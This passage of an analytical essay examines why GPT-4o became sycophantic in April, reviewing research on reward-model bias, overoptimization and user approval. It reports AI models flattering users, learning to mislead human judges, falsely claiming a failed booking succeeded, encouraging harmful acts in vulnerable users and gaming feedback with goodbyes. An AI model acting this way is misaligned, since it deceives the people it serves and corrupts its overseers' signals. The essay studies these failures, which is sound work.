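For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, 64 with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. They scored all the answers with public reward models that other developers had trained on human comparisons.

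Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and correcting answers had the higher average on the rest. The share favouring agreement was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar across three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Training on such a reward would push the model toward sycophancy on some questions and away from it on others. The overall result would depend on how many questions favoured each kind of answer and how large the differences in reward were.

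To test whether the gap predicts behaviour, Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This favours high-reward answers without changing the model's weights. If every agreeing answer outscored every candid one, picking the best of four answers from the cereal cafe model would raise agreement from 30% to 76%, because a candid answer would be picked only if all four were candid. Real scores overlap, so the effect is weaker.

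The researchers had measured each prompt's gap on answers from a different model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. In a separate comparison, a public model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from.

These results support the claim that a tilted reward moves behaviour in the direction of the tilt, but they are weaker evidence about where the tilt came from. Shapira and colleagues scored answers with reward models and didn't ask people to compare them, so they measured $\Delta$ but not $B$. A gap in favour of agreement could therefore come from raters or from errors in the reward model. It could also come from style, because the instruction to support the user may also have made answers warmer or more assertive, and the experiments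 didn't control for length or for how emotional the answers were.

The experiments also differ from the April episode because nearly all the prompts they describe have a correct answer, whereas GPT-4o's best-known failures involved praise for business ideas and support for rash decisions. Theorem 1 applies to any behaviour that can be scored, including praise, but the 30–40% figure doesn't apply to the April episode. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's posts as consistent with their account but have no data from GPT-4o. They suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, which is how ChatGPT's thumbs ratings work.

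### When several changes combine

OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the changes in the April update had each "looked beneficial individually", but that it believed they had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. The same mathematics shows how this could happen. If the total reward is a weighted sum of several signals, its mean gap is the weighted sum of their mean gaps.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old reward scored agreeing answers 1.0 lower than candid ones, mostly because of the primary signal. Three changes each raise that gap by 0.4. The starting model agrees 30% of the time, and the tilt strength is 4:

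| Changes included | Gap in favour of agreement | Answers that agree after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 1% |
| Any one | −0.6 | 4% |
| Any two | −0.2 | 16% |
| All three | +0.2 | 49% |

Engineers who tested each change separately would find that training still reduced agreement, from 30% to 4%. Combining two of the changes would make the reward discourage flattery less strongly, and combining all three would make it encourage flattery.

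The example simplifies OpenAI's account by treating every change as a change to the reward. Memory adds information from a user's earlier conversations to the model's input, and fresher data may have changed the starting model. Either could make agreement more common without changing the reward. If the starting model agreed 40% of the time instead of 30%, the full set of changes would take it to 60% instead of 49%. OpenAI wrote that memory sometimes worsened the effects of sycophancy, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

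A signal can also lose influence while its weight stays the same, because its effect on which of two answers scores higher overall depends on its weight multiplied by the difference between the scores it gives them. Suppose the primary signal has 80% of the weight but scores candid answers only 0.02 higher than flattering ones, while the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight and scores flattering answers 0.3 higher. The primary signal then contributes 0.016 in favour of candour and the thumbs signal 0.06 in favour of flattery, so flattering answers get the higher total score.

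Lambert proposes a similar explanation. He thinks the reward model trained on thumbs ratings was too easy to over-optimize, and he writes that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always climb "the simplest one". In *Lecture 9* of his course on training language models, he repeats that the thumbs signal overpowered the primary rewards and calls the explanation his intuition. "Always" is too strong for the ideal solution above, which adds up all the signals, simple or not. But real training stops after a limited number of steps, and a model can probably learn to add praise faster than to give better business advice. The thumbs score could then rise first and shape the released model, even if longer training would have produced a different result.

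OpenAI's diagnosis that the reward signals were badly mixed doesn't settle whether the reward model or the choice of approval as a target was at fault. It explains why training began to reward flattery in April, but not whether the thumbs score was accurate. If the score was accurate, giving it more influence moved the target closer to what users approve of, as the faithful reading holds. If it overrated flattery, the extra influence amplified its errors, which fits the exploitation reading.

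As OpenAI describes it, the mixing diagnosis is a form of the faithful reading, because it places the preference for agreement in the users' ratings. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The main alternative is that memory or fresher data caused most of the increase in sycophancy. The model could then have become more sycophantic without any rating or score favouring flattery, in which case neither reading would describe what happened. OpenAI's remarks on memory make memory a less likely main cause, but OpenAI has said nothing comparable about the fresher data.

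### How far the thumbs signal is to blame

OpenAI connects the thumbs signal with the problem more directly than any other ingredient. But it calls this an early assessment and says only that user feedback was "likely amplifying the shift we saw", which leaves open whether the shift had another origin. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that OpenAI's teams examined the ingredients of HH, the April version, and "discovered the culprit", which was giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

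Both accounts could be true. With three equal changes, removing the thumbs signal would cut agreement from 49% to 16%, and an engineer might reasonably blame it, but removing either of the others would have the same effect. The changes may also have contributed unequally. If the thumbs signal had raised the gap by 0.9 and the other two changes by 0.15 each, the final gap would again be +0.2. Removing the thumbs signal would then cut agreement to 3%, while removing one of the others would leave it at 34%. The thumbs signal alone would have produced a gap of −0.1, so it too could have passed a separate test. OpenAI's statement that each change looked good by itself therefore doesn't show that they contributed equally.

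OpenAI's two posts also differ on how new the signal was. On 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback but treated thumbs ratings as a routine part of training, while on 2 May it called them an additional signal. If the later post means that thumbs data had never before entered the reward directly, adding it coincided with the failure and is an obvious possible cause. If earlier versions had already learned from the same ratings in much the same way, the ratings alone can't explain why April was worse, and a larger weight or an interaction with the other changes is a more likely cause.

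The March version, GG, is further evidence that the thumbs signal was not the whole cause, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the versions Altman had called too sycophantic. They also report that in March Altman and other leaders received an influx of emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If OpenAI introduced the thumbs signal only in April, something else had already made the model sycophantic. But if OpenAI had used thumbs data in some other way for GG, user feedback may have contributed to both versions.

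None of this is a measurement of GG. Altman's remark was a short post on X, OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, and the emails may have come from people using an earlier version, since OpenAI released GG only in late March. Users also objected to HH within days and far more loudly, so something in the April update probably made the problem worse. The evidence from March mainly affects the estimate of how large a push the update needed. If the gap had already risen to −0.2 before April, a single change of +0.4 would have been enough to make it positive.

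User approval also influenced the outcome after training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that HH stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Choosing one of several models by user approval works like best-of-N sampling, with whole models in place of single answers. If users preferred the more flattering versions, this step would have favoured flattery even if the thumbs signal had been removed from training, though the added pressure was probably modest with only a handful of finalists.

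OpenAI could settle much of this by running a sycophancy test on models trained with each of the eight possible combinations of the three changes. Because OpenAI says it tests changes separately before combining them, it may already have five of these models: one with no changes, three with a single change and one with all three. It would still need to train the three models with two changes each. Running the same test on GG and the version before it would show how much of the sycophancy was already there in March.

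## Whether the model exploited errors in the feedback

The exploitation reading is right only if the reward model mispredicted users' ratings, or GPT-4o's answers deceived or manipulated the people rating them. Researchers have produced each of these failures in experiments, which give some idea of what it would have looked like in April.

### Errors in the clicks

A reward model trained on clicks learns only from people who click. At Meta, hearts were rare and unevenly spread. Han and colleagues found that they clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the chatbot, and that users often gave one to end a conversation warmly.

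Feedback scores can be distorted when users who like an answer click more often than those who don't. Suppose 1,000 users each receive a flattering answer, and 300 of them like it. If 10% of those 300 click thumbs-up and 2% of the other 700 click thumbs-down, OpenAI receives 30 thumbs-up and 14 thumbs-down. The answer would have 68% approval among people who clicked, although only 30% of users liked it. More clicks would make the 68% more precise but no closer to 30%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point about paid raters, whose independent errors average out as the data grow while a consistent bias in one direction remains.

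A reward model trained on such clicks would accurately reflect the preferences of people who click, but not those of users in general. The thumbs ratings in OpenAI's A/B test might not have revealed this error, because they presumably came from the same kinds of people. The usage figures should have been less affected, since people can use ChatGPT without rating it.

A click also gives little detail. If an answer opens with praise, corrects a mistake and ends with a joke, a thumbs-up doesn't show which part the user liked, and in a long conversation the user may be thinking of an earlier answer. Han and colleagues estimated how much this matters using public comparisons in which annotators had chosen the better of two answers. They kept one answer at random from each pair, labelled it good or bad, and trained a reward model on these single answers. The model's accuracy at picking the better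 answer in new pairs was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on full pairs, so the lack of detail is probably a minor problem by itself. But annotators had judged every pair, so the test doesn't account for how unevenly real users click.

Meta's heart model had another fault that is more relevant to flattery. Users often gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct, but the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. The team considered it useful mainly for improving tone or style. Training on such a score pushes a policy toward a warmer tone and barely toward better facts, even if users value both.

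### When training outruns the reward model

A reward model that predicts ratings of old answers well can still fail on the answers that training produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls this difference in accuracy a reward-model generalization gap. For instance, if longer answers tended to win in the ratings, the policy may learn to write needlessly long ones, which were rare in the ratings but still score highly. Researchers call it overoptimization when further training raises the score while the answers get worse.

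Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Buying enough human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

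$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and $d$ measures how far training has moved the policy. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much of the early improvement is real, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The gold score peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies and more comparisons weakened the effect. A KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping the training early.

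Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the true reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy and never falls. For it to fall, the proxy must have some other kind of error, such as giving very high scores to unusual answers that raters would dislike.

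*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and fits Gao and colleagues' curve to them. It also reports that smaller models extrapolate more strongly from simple features such as length. Praise is probably about as easy to detect as length, so a reward model could extrapolate from it too.

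A reward model's accuracy on held-out ratings also poorly predicts how well it will work in training. Wang and colleagues describe reward models that reason before giving a score. These predicted preferences better than simpler models did, but the advantage often shrank or reversed once a policy was trained against them.

One might expect OpenAI's huge supply of clicks to offer some protection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that it offers surprisingly little. In their theory, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

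$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL distance that training may cover. If data are the limit, going from a million comparisons to 100 million raises the ceiling by only about 15%. Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion, which picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best gold score grew about as slowly as the formula predicts, even when random noise had flipped a third of the labels.

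In Gao and colleagues' and Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a machine replaces the human raters, so a falling gold score corresponds to answers that people would rate lower. If GPT-4o had been severely overoptimized in this sense, users should have liked the April version less than the previous one. In OpenAI's A/B test, they seemed to like it more. This is evidence against severe overoptimization, but not against a milder form in which approval rose less than the reward model predicted.

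### Meta's hearts

Meta's study is the closest published parallel to the April update, because real users rated the results. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted who would still be using the chatbot in the second week. If a user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up.

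Before training on the heart model, the team used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on their answers to 10,000 fixed prompts. Each version's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users had tried that version. This is good evidence that a reward model can predict clicks accurately, which the faithful reading requires. However, Meta had not optimized any of the ten versions for hearts, so the result doesn't show whether the score still predicts hearts once a chatbot is trained to increase it.

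The three models that Meta trained with different weights on hearts are a better test of that. Han and colleagues report each model's average predicted score and its live result, and dividing the scores gives the gain that the reward model predicted:

| Weight on hearts | Average predicted score | Predicted gain | Live gain in hearts | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | – | – | 0.72% |
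| 0.1 | 0.0260 | 18% | 9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 | 33% | 28% | 2.8% |

The comparison is rough because the team had oversampled hearts in the reward model's training data, so only relative changes are meaningful, and because the live prompts differed from the fixed set. Taken at face value, most of the predicted gain at the higher weight was real approval, but only about half was at the lower weight. Both predictions, however, fall within the 95% confidence intervals for the live gains, which run from 0.7% to 18.7% at the lower weight and from 18.7% to 37.4% at the higher. Meta's figures therefore don't show that training broke the link between score and hearts, although they are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable error.

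The "bye" column shows the reward hacking the team found. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. The goodbye usually accompanied the good mood without causing it, but the reward model still scored it highly. After training, both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the model with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to someone typing gibberish. This favours the exploitation reading, since the training reinforced behaviour that had only coincided with approval in the old ratings.

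But the goodbyes can explain only a small part of the live gain in hearts. Their share of answers rose by about 2 percentage points. Even if every additional goodbye received hearts at twice the usual rate, the total would rise by about 2%, but Meta observed 28%. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users apparently liked that tone, which favours the faithful reading unless the tone misled them.

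April's flattery resembles the bubbly tone more than the goodbyes, because it ran through whole answers and many people could have enjoyed it. A warm tone may also bring sycophancy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth increased the odds of a wrong answer, by a factor about 25% larger when the user had stated a belief. If this happened in April, users may have rewarded warmth and received agreement as a side effect. Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, so their study can't show whether it happened at Meta.

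### Answers that deceive raters

A reward model can predict every rating correctly and still reward wrong answers if they fool the raters. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training leads models to produce such answers. In a task about long passages, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one built from judgments of such arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. In a programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed two simple tests, which imitated how people checked code in a pilot study.

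The researchers then paid 45 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points in programming. Correctness barely changed. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct, went up sharply:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
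|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. The judges spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so they weren't making less effort. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often and got more answers right. The imperfect rewards therefore probably caused the deception, even though nobody had designed them to encourage it.

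The Chatbot Arena result is the most relevant to ChatGPT, because those preferences come from people trying out chatbots and the flaw carried over to paid judges who were looking for errors. Ordinary users have no such incentive and may be easier to fool when the answer praises their own idea. But the experiment can test for deception only because each question has a correct answer that the judges were trying to find. Someone who asks about a cereal cafe may want encouragement, so a thumbs-up doesn't show that she believed the assessment. Wen and colleagues establish that training can make answers more misleading without making them better, but their results don't show how often a thumbs-up for flattery rests on a false belief.

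### Answers that manipulate raters

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In every round, they collected feedback on the newest version of the model and trained directly on that feedback, without a reward model, so whatever went wrong came from the feedback itself.

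Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and took different forms in different settings. When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, the model learned to deceive the user by claiming that the booking had succeeded. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the risks, and users who went ahead and enjoyed the experience gave better ratings. With political questions, the model learned to agree with the most extreme opinions. Williams and colleagues treat all of these as gaming the feedback, but the political result fits the faithful reading better than the exploitation reading, because the simulated users liked agreement and got it.

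In the best-known part of the study, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use. The researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval. The prompt described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when gameable users were 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

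Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after this training. When only 2% of users were gameable, the differences from the original model disappeared. A general sycophancy test before the April release might therefore have missed behaviour aimed at a few vulnerable people. Using a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked in some settings and backfired in others. In the booking task, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

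The study's main weakness is that the researchers built the vulnerability into the simulated users. It shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such a vulnerability, but does not measure how many real people have it. Simulated users may also make manipulation look more common than it is. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) finds more manipulative cues in conversations with synthetic participants than in those with real ones.

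That study also distinguishes trying to influence people from succeeding. In its experiments on public policy, a language model acting as judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of the tested model's answers when the researchers had explicitly steered it toward manipulation, and in 8.8% when they hadn't. Some of the cues correlated with changes in people's beliefs, but the correlations were mixed. Finding manipulative language in GPT-4o's answers would therefore not be enough to show that it changed people's beliefs, let alone their ratings.

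Targeting is also a poor match for the behaviour that made the news. A model that had learned to target vulnerable users would have behaved well with most people, but GPT-4o praised joke business plans from people who were plainly testing it. It might still have treated vulnerable users worse, particularly since the memory feature gave it information from their earlier conversations. The public examples can't show whether it did, because they don't include controlled comparisons between users.

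### Signs of exploitation in GPT-4o

All of these explanations assume that training on feedback made the model more sycophantic, but recent evidence gives some reason to doubt that most sycophancy arises this way. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one family, the share of answers that matched the user's opinion rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a later stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

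These models didn't learn from live clicks, so the study provides little evidence of how strongly a thumbs signal can influence a model. A tendency from earlier training can't by itself explain why users noticed a change within days of an update. But the last result shows that sycophancy can rise sharply during a stage that uses no human ratings. OpenAI hasn't said what training produced the April update's gains in science and mathematics, or whether it affected the model's tone.

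If the feedback was responsible, the next question is how users took the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed sycophancy, stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. If such users disliked an answer that the reward model had scored highly, the learned reward did not match their preferences. Others may recognize flattery and enjoy it, in which case their approval is sincere, whereas users who are taken in by flattery give misled approval.

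These cases can be hard to separate even when users explain themselves. One person quoted in that study called the behaviour manipulation that doesn't benefit the user and added, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." That user understood what the chatbot was doing. A thumbs-up from them would be sincere if loneliness had changed what they wanted, but not if it had only weakened their ability to resist.

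OpenAI could look for overoptimization by comparing predicted ratings with new user ratings for successive versions of the model from training. If the predicted ratings kept rising while the actual ratings levelled off or fell, that would match the pattern Gao and colleagues found. Asking a random sample of users for ratings, and following up with those who don't respond, would reduce the bias that comes from some users rating responses more often than others.

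A test for deception should be closer to Wen and colleagues' design. Users could read either the old or the new model's assessment of a business plan and then estimate the plan's chances, with independent experts judging the same plans. If weak plans looked sounder to people who had read the new model's answers, the flattery misled them. To find manipulation, OpenAI could give the model identical requests from users with different histories and inspect the conversations that earned the highest rewards. Williams and colleagues recommend checking outputs from the training distribution, which outsiders can't do without the data.

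OpenAI has published no results of this kind. The public record consists mostly of complaints and screenshots, and it is skewed toward flattery that failed, because people who believed the praise had little reason to complain. The backlash shows that many users recognized the April model's flattery, but it can't show how many others believed it. The emails Altman received in March suggest that some users were strongly attached to the chatbot even before the April update, but they don't show how those users rated its answers or whether their ratings were ever used in training.

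## Whether users approved of the sycophantic answers

The faithful-optimization reading holds only if users sincerely approved of the more sycophantic answers. They would have to have preferred the April version to the one before it, at least partly because of the sycophancy, and been willing to stand by that preference once they knew how freely the model praised everyone. OpenAI's tests before launch covered only the preference, so the rest of the evidence has to come from users' later reactions and from studies of other chatbots.

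### What the A/B test measured

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the small group who had used the new version in A/B tests seemed to have liked it. Four employees went further, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither account gives the number of participants, the length of the test or the size of the differences.

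"Liked" could refer to any of four things, and OpenAI measured three of them:

| Kind of approval | What it records | Evidence from April |
|---|---|---|
| A click | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the few users who rate an answer | Measured before launch |
| A side-by-side preference | Which of two answers a user picks | Measured before launch |
| Returning | Whether a user comes back | Measured before launch, reportedly higher for HH |
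| Endorsement on reflection | Whether a user still approves later, knowing how the model treats others and how its advice turned out | Not measured |

These measures of approval can disagree. A user may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up but pick a plainer one when shown both, because the comparison makes the flattery easier to notice. Users may also return out of habit or dependence. A study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that extended daily use of ChatGPT was correlated with worse outcomes for users, though it cautions that this doesn't establish causation. A higher return rate is therefore poor evidence that the answers were good for users, even if it is some evidence that users approved of them.

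The test was small relative to ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, but large in absolute terms. If, to use invented numbers, each version went to 0.1% of users (500,000 people) and one in a hundred rated an answer, OpenAI would have 5,000 ratings per version. A thumbs-up rate of 70% would then have a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. Choosing the best of several versions adds a bias, because the winner tends to have been lucky in its sample. If five versions were equally popular, the winner's measured rate would be about 0.75 points too high on average. Chance could explain a lead of that size, but not a lead of several points.

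Even a large lead wouldn't show that users liked sycophancy. The engineers had also tried to make the candidates better at science, coding and what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call "fuzzier traits, like intuition", and had been improving ChatGPT's memory. Users may have preferred HH because it solved more of their problems, but only tolerated the flattery. The article says that users clearly "liked flattery too much", but gives no figures. OpenAI could check by splitting the results by type of conversation. If the lead was largest when users discussed their own ideas and decisions, that would suggest they liked the flattery, just as Meta's hearts increased most in companionship and role-play.

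OpenAI's tone team, Model Behavior, objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI says its expert testers spend significant time with each new model and know the Model Spec well, so they were more likely to notice a pattern than a user who saw only the answers to her own questions. These objections show that the sycophancy was noticeable before launch, but not that ordinary users disliked it. The complaint about eagerness also offers another explanation for HH's return rate, since a model that keeps conversations going may bring people back whether or not they enjoy its praise.

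### How the backlash fits with the test

Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that once HH was public, OpenAI's "most vocal users hated it". OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days before it decided to act, but it hasn't said whether thumbs ratings or return rates fell during those days. Those figures would be more informative than the A/B test or the complaints, because by then the update had reached everyone.

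The backlash and the test results can both be accurate, because a model that most users prefer can still upset a large number of people. Suppose 80% of users slightly prefer HH and 20% strongly dislike it. HH would win 80–20 in a side-by-side test that only counts choices. Among 500 million weekly users, the 20% would be 100 million people, and if one in a thousand complained online, there would be 100,000 complaints.

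The people who complained may also not have been typical users. People who post about a chatbot on X or Reddit probably use it more than most and compare its versions more closely. The reporters' phrase "most vocal users" implies such a difference, but no one has published a survey of ordinary users from that weekend.

Users might also have liked each answer on its own but tired of the flattery as it was repeated. Compliments mean less when every message gets one, and a test that rates answers one at a time wouldn't detect this. However, people who tired of HH during the test should have returned less often, and OpenAI's employees said that HH's users returned more often. If users took longer than the test to tire of it, it's hard to see how this could have caused a backlash within two days.

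Publicity can't explain the first complaints, but it may have changed some minds over the weekend, as screenshots of praise for absurd business plans spread. A user whose plan had been highly praised could now see that the model had given similar praise to "shit on a stick". If she stopped believing the praise, her earlier approval was misled, because it had depended on not knowing how the model responded to everyone else. If she joined in the mockery only to avoid looking foolish, her earlier approval may have been sincere.

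The best-supported of these explanations is that the backlash came from a vocal minority, because it requires only that the reports of the test and the backlash are both correct. Nobody can assess whether the test result was due to chance without the sample sizes, and the only evidence for the publicity explanation is timing.

### Thumbs ratings of Claude

Some of the best evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings comes from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated this way between late 2024 and late 2025. They studied how users rate conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

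The researchers used language models to classify the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales. The first, reality distortion potential, covers whether the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. The second measures how far the user hands over moral judgments to the chatbot, and the third how far they hand over personal decisions and actions. Over 95% of the grades checked were within one level of the human grade. This is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, because an error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one.

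The scale for reality distortion most closely matches what GPT-4o did in April. A conversation counts as moderate if, for instance, Claude validates a questionable belief, and as severe if it confirms a delusion. Such distortion most often arose through sycophantic validation.

On all three scales, conversations graded moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations in general. Sharma and colleagues plot the shares in a chart but describe only the direction of the differences in their discussion. They found the same pattern in every subject area, so it can't be only because people rate relationship advice more generously than code.

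This finding supports the claim that users reward validation, but it compares different conversations, so it doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more candid answer. People who confide in a chatbot may also be fond of it and rate all its answers highly. And because the ratings apply to whole conversations, users may have been rewarding something other than the validation. In its summary of the study, Anthropic warns that people who leave ratings may be unrepresentative, and that very good and very bad conversations are probably overrepresented. This is less of a problem for comparing Claude with GPT-4o, because OpenAI's thumbs ratings presumably came from a similar mix of people.

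When a conversation contained signs that the user had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgments against their own values, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted and came back to say, "it wasn't me". When there were signs that the user had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, the share stayed above average.

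Those last ratings are a problem for the view that the model faithfully optimized for approval. A user who thanks Claude for exposing a conspiracy that doesn't exist approves because of a false belief. If Claude's answers produced that belief, Claude misled him into approving. But many of these users already suspected a conspiracy and asked Claude to confirm it. Some might have wanted it confirmed whether or not it was true.

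Cases this serious are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, which didn't depend on ratings, about 1 in 1,300 had severe reality distortion potential. If the rate for HH was similarly low, such conversations would barely have moved the averages in OpenAI's A/B test, however users rated them.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering answers. They generated 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers chose the best from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering replies didn't change substantially as the samples grew, so the preference model neither favoured nor discouraged them much, although users' clicks had seemed to favour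 them.

A reward built from raw clicks might therefore favour validation more than one built from broader judgments, which is roughly what OpenAI thinks happened in April. The evidence is indirect. The clicks came from real conversations, while the preference model's choices came from artificial ones. The researchers also found their automatic grader sometimes classified similar replies differently.

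### Experiments with sycophantic advice

An experiment can show whether sycophancy itself makes people rate an answer more highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum where readers judge who is in the wrong in a quarrel. The researchers chose four posts in which readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read either a reply that took the poster's side or one that agreed with the readers. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

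In the third experiment of the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. One version of the model was instructed to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was instructed to treat them as the opposite.

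Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows the estimated difference that the sycophantic version made, in points:

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
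| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the sycophantic responses as better and were more inclined to come back for similar advice. They also had more trust in the model's ability and integrity. Yet these responses made them more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read a sycophantic response apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

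The effect on quality ratings is modest, but it may be enough for training to make a model much more agreeable. The confidence interval for the live chat implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If they were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic model would be higher than one of the critical model about 59% of the time. In the invented cereal cafe example, training turned a 62% preference into 76% agreement. Under the same strong tilt, a 59% preference would raise agreement from 30% to about 65%.

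That calculation assumes that the alternative to flattery is criticism, as it was in the experiments. The experiments had no neutral version for comparison because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results show that people prefer a model that sides with them to one that calls their conduct unacceptable. In April, the choice was between a very flattering GPT-4o and an older, less flattering one that was still not very critical. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o was among 11 models that, on average, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. A user who dislikes criticism might have been satisfied with that version and found HH excessive.

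The experiments also tested a warm tone separately from taking the user's side, and warmth alone had no significant effect on quality ratings or the intention to return. If this holds more widely, users who liked HH were responding more to its endorsement of their ideas than to its friendliness. At Meta, hearts increased along with a bubbly tone, which suggests the opposite, but nobody measured whether Meta's model also agreed with users more.

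The preference for sycophantic replies was fairly general: Cheng and colleagues found no significant differences in how sycophancy affected ratings across personality, attitudes to AI and other traits. This weakly supports the view that ordinary users, not only lonely or vulnerable ones, would have approved of HH. However, the study measured returning by asking participants after one session whether they intended to, whereas OpenAI could observe whether users actually came back.

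It is also less certain than the table suggests that the participants were worse off. In the imagined conflicts, Reddit readers had already judged the post's author to be in the wrong. But for the real conflicts, the researchers looked for ambiguous cases and had no independent verdict, so some participants may have had good reason not to apologize.

### Approval on reflection

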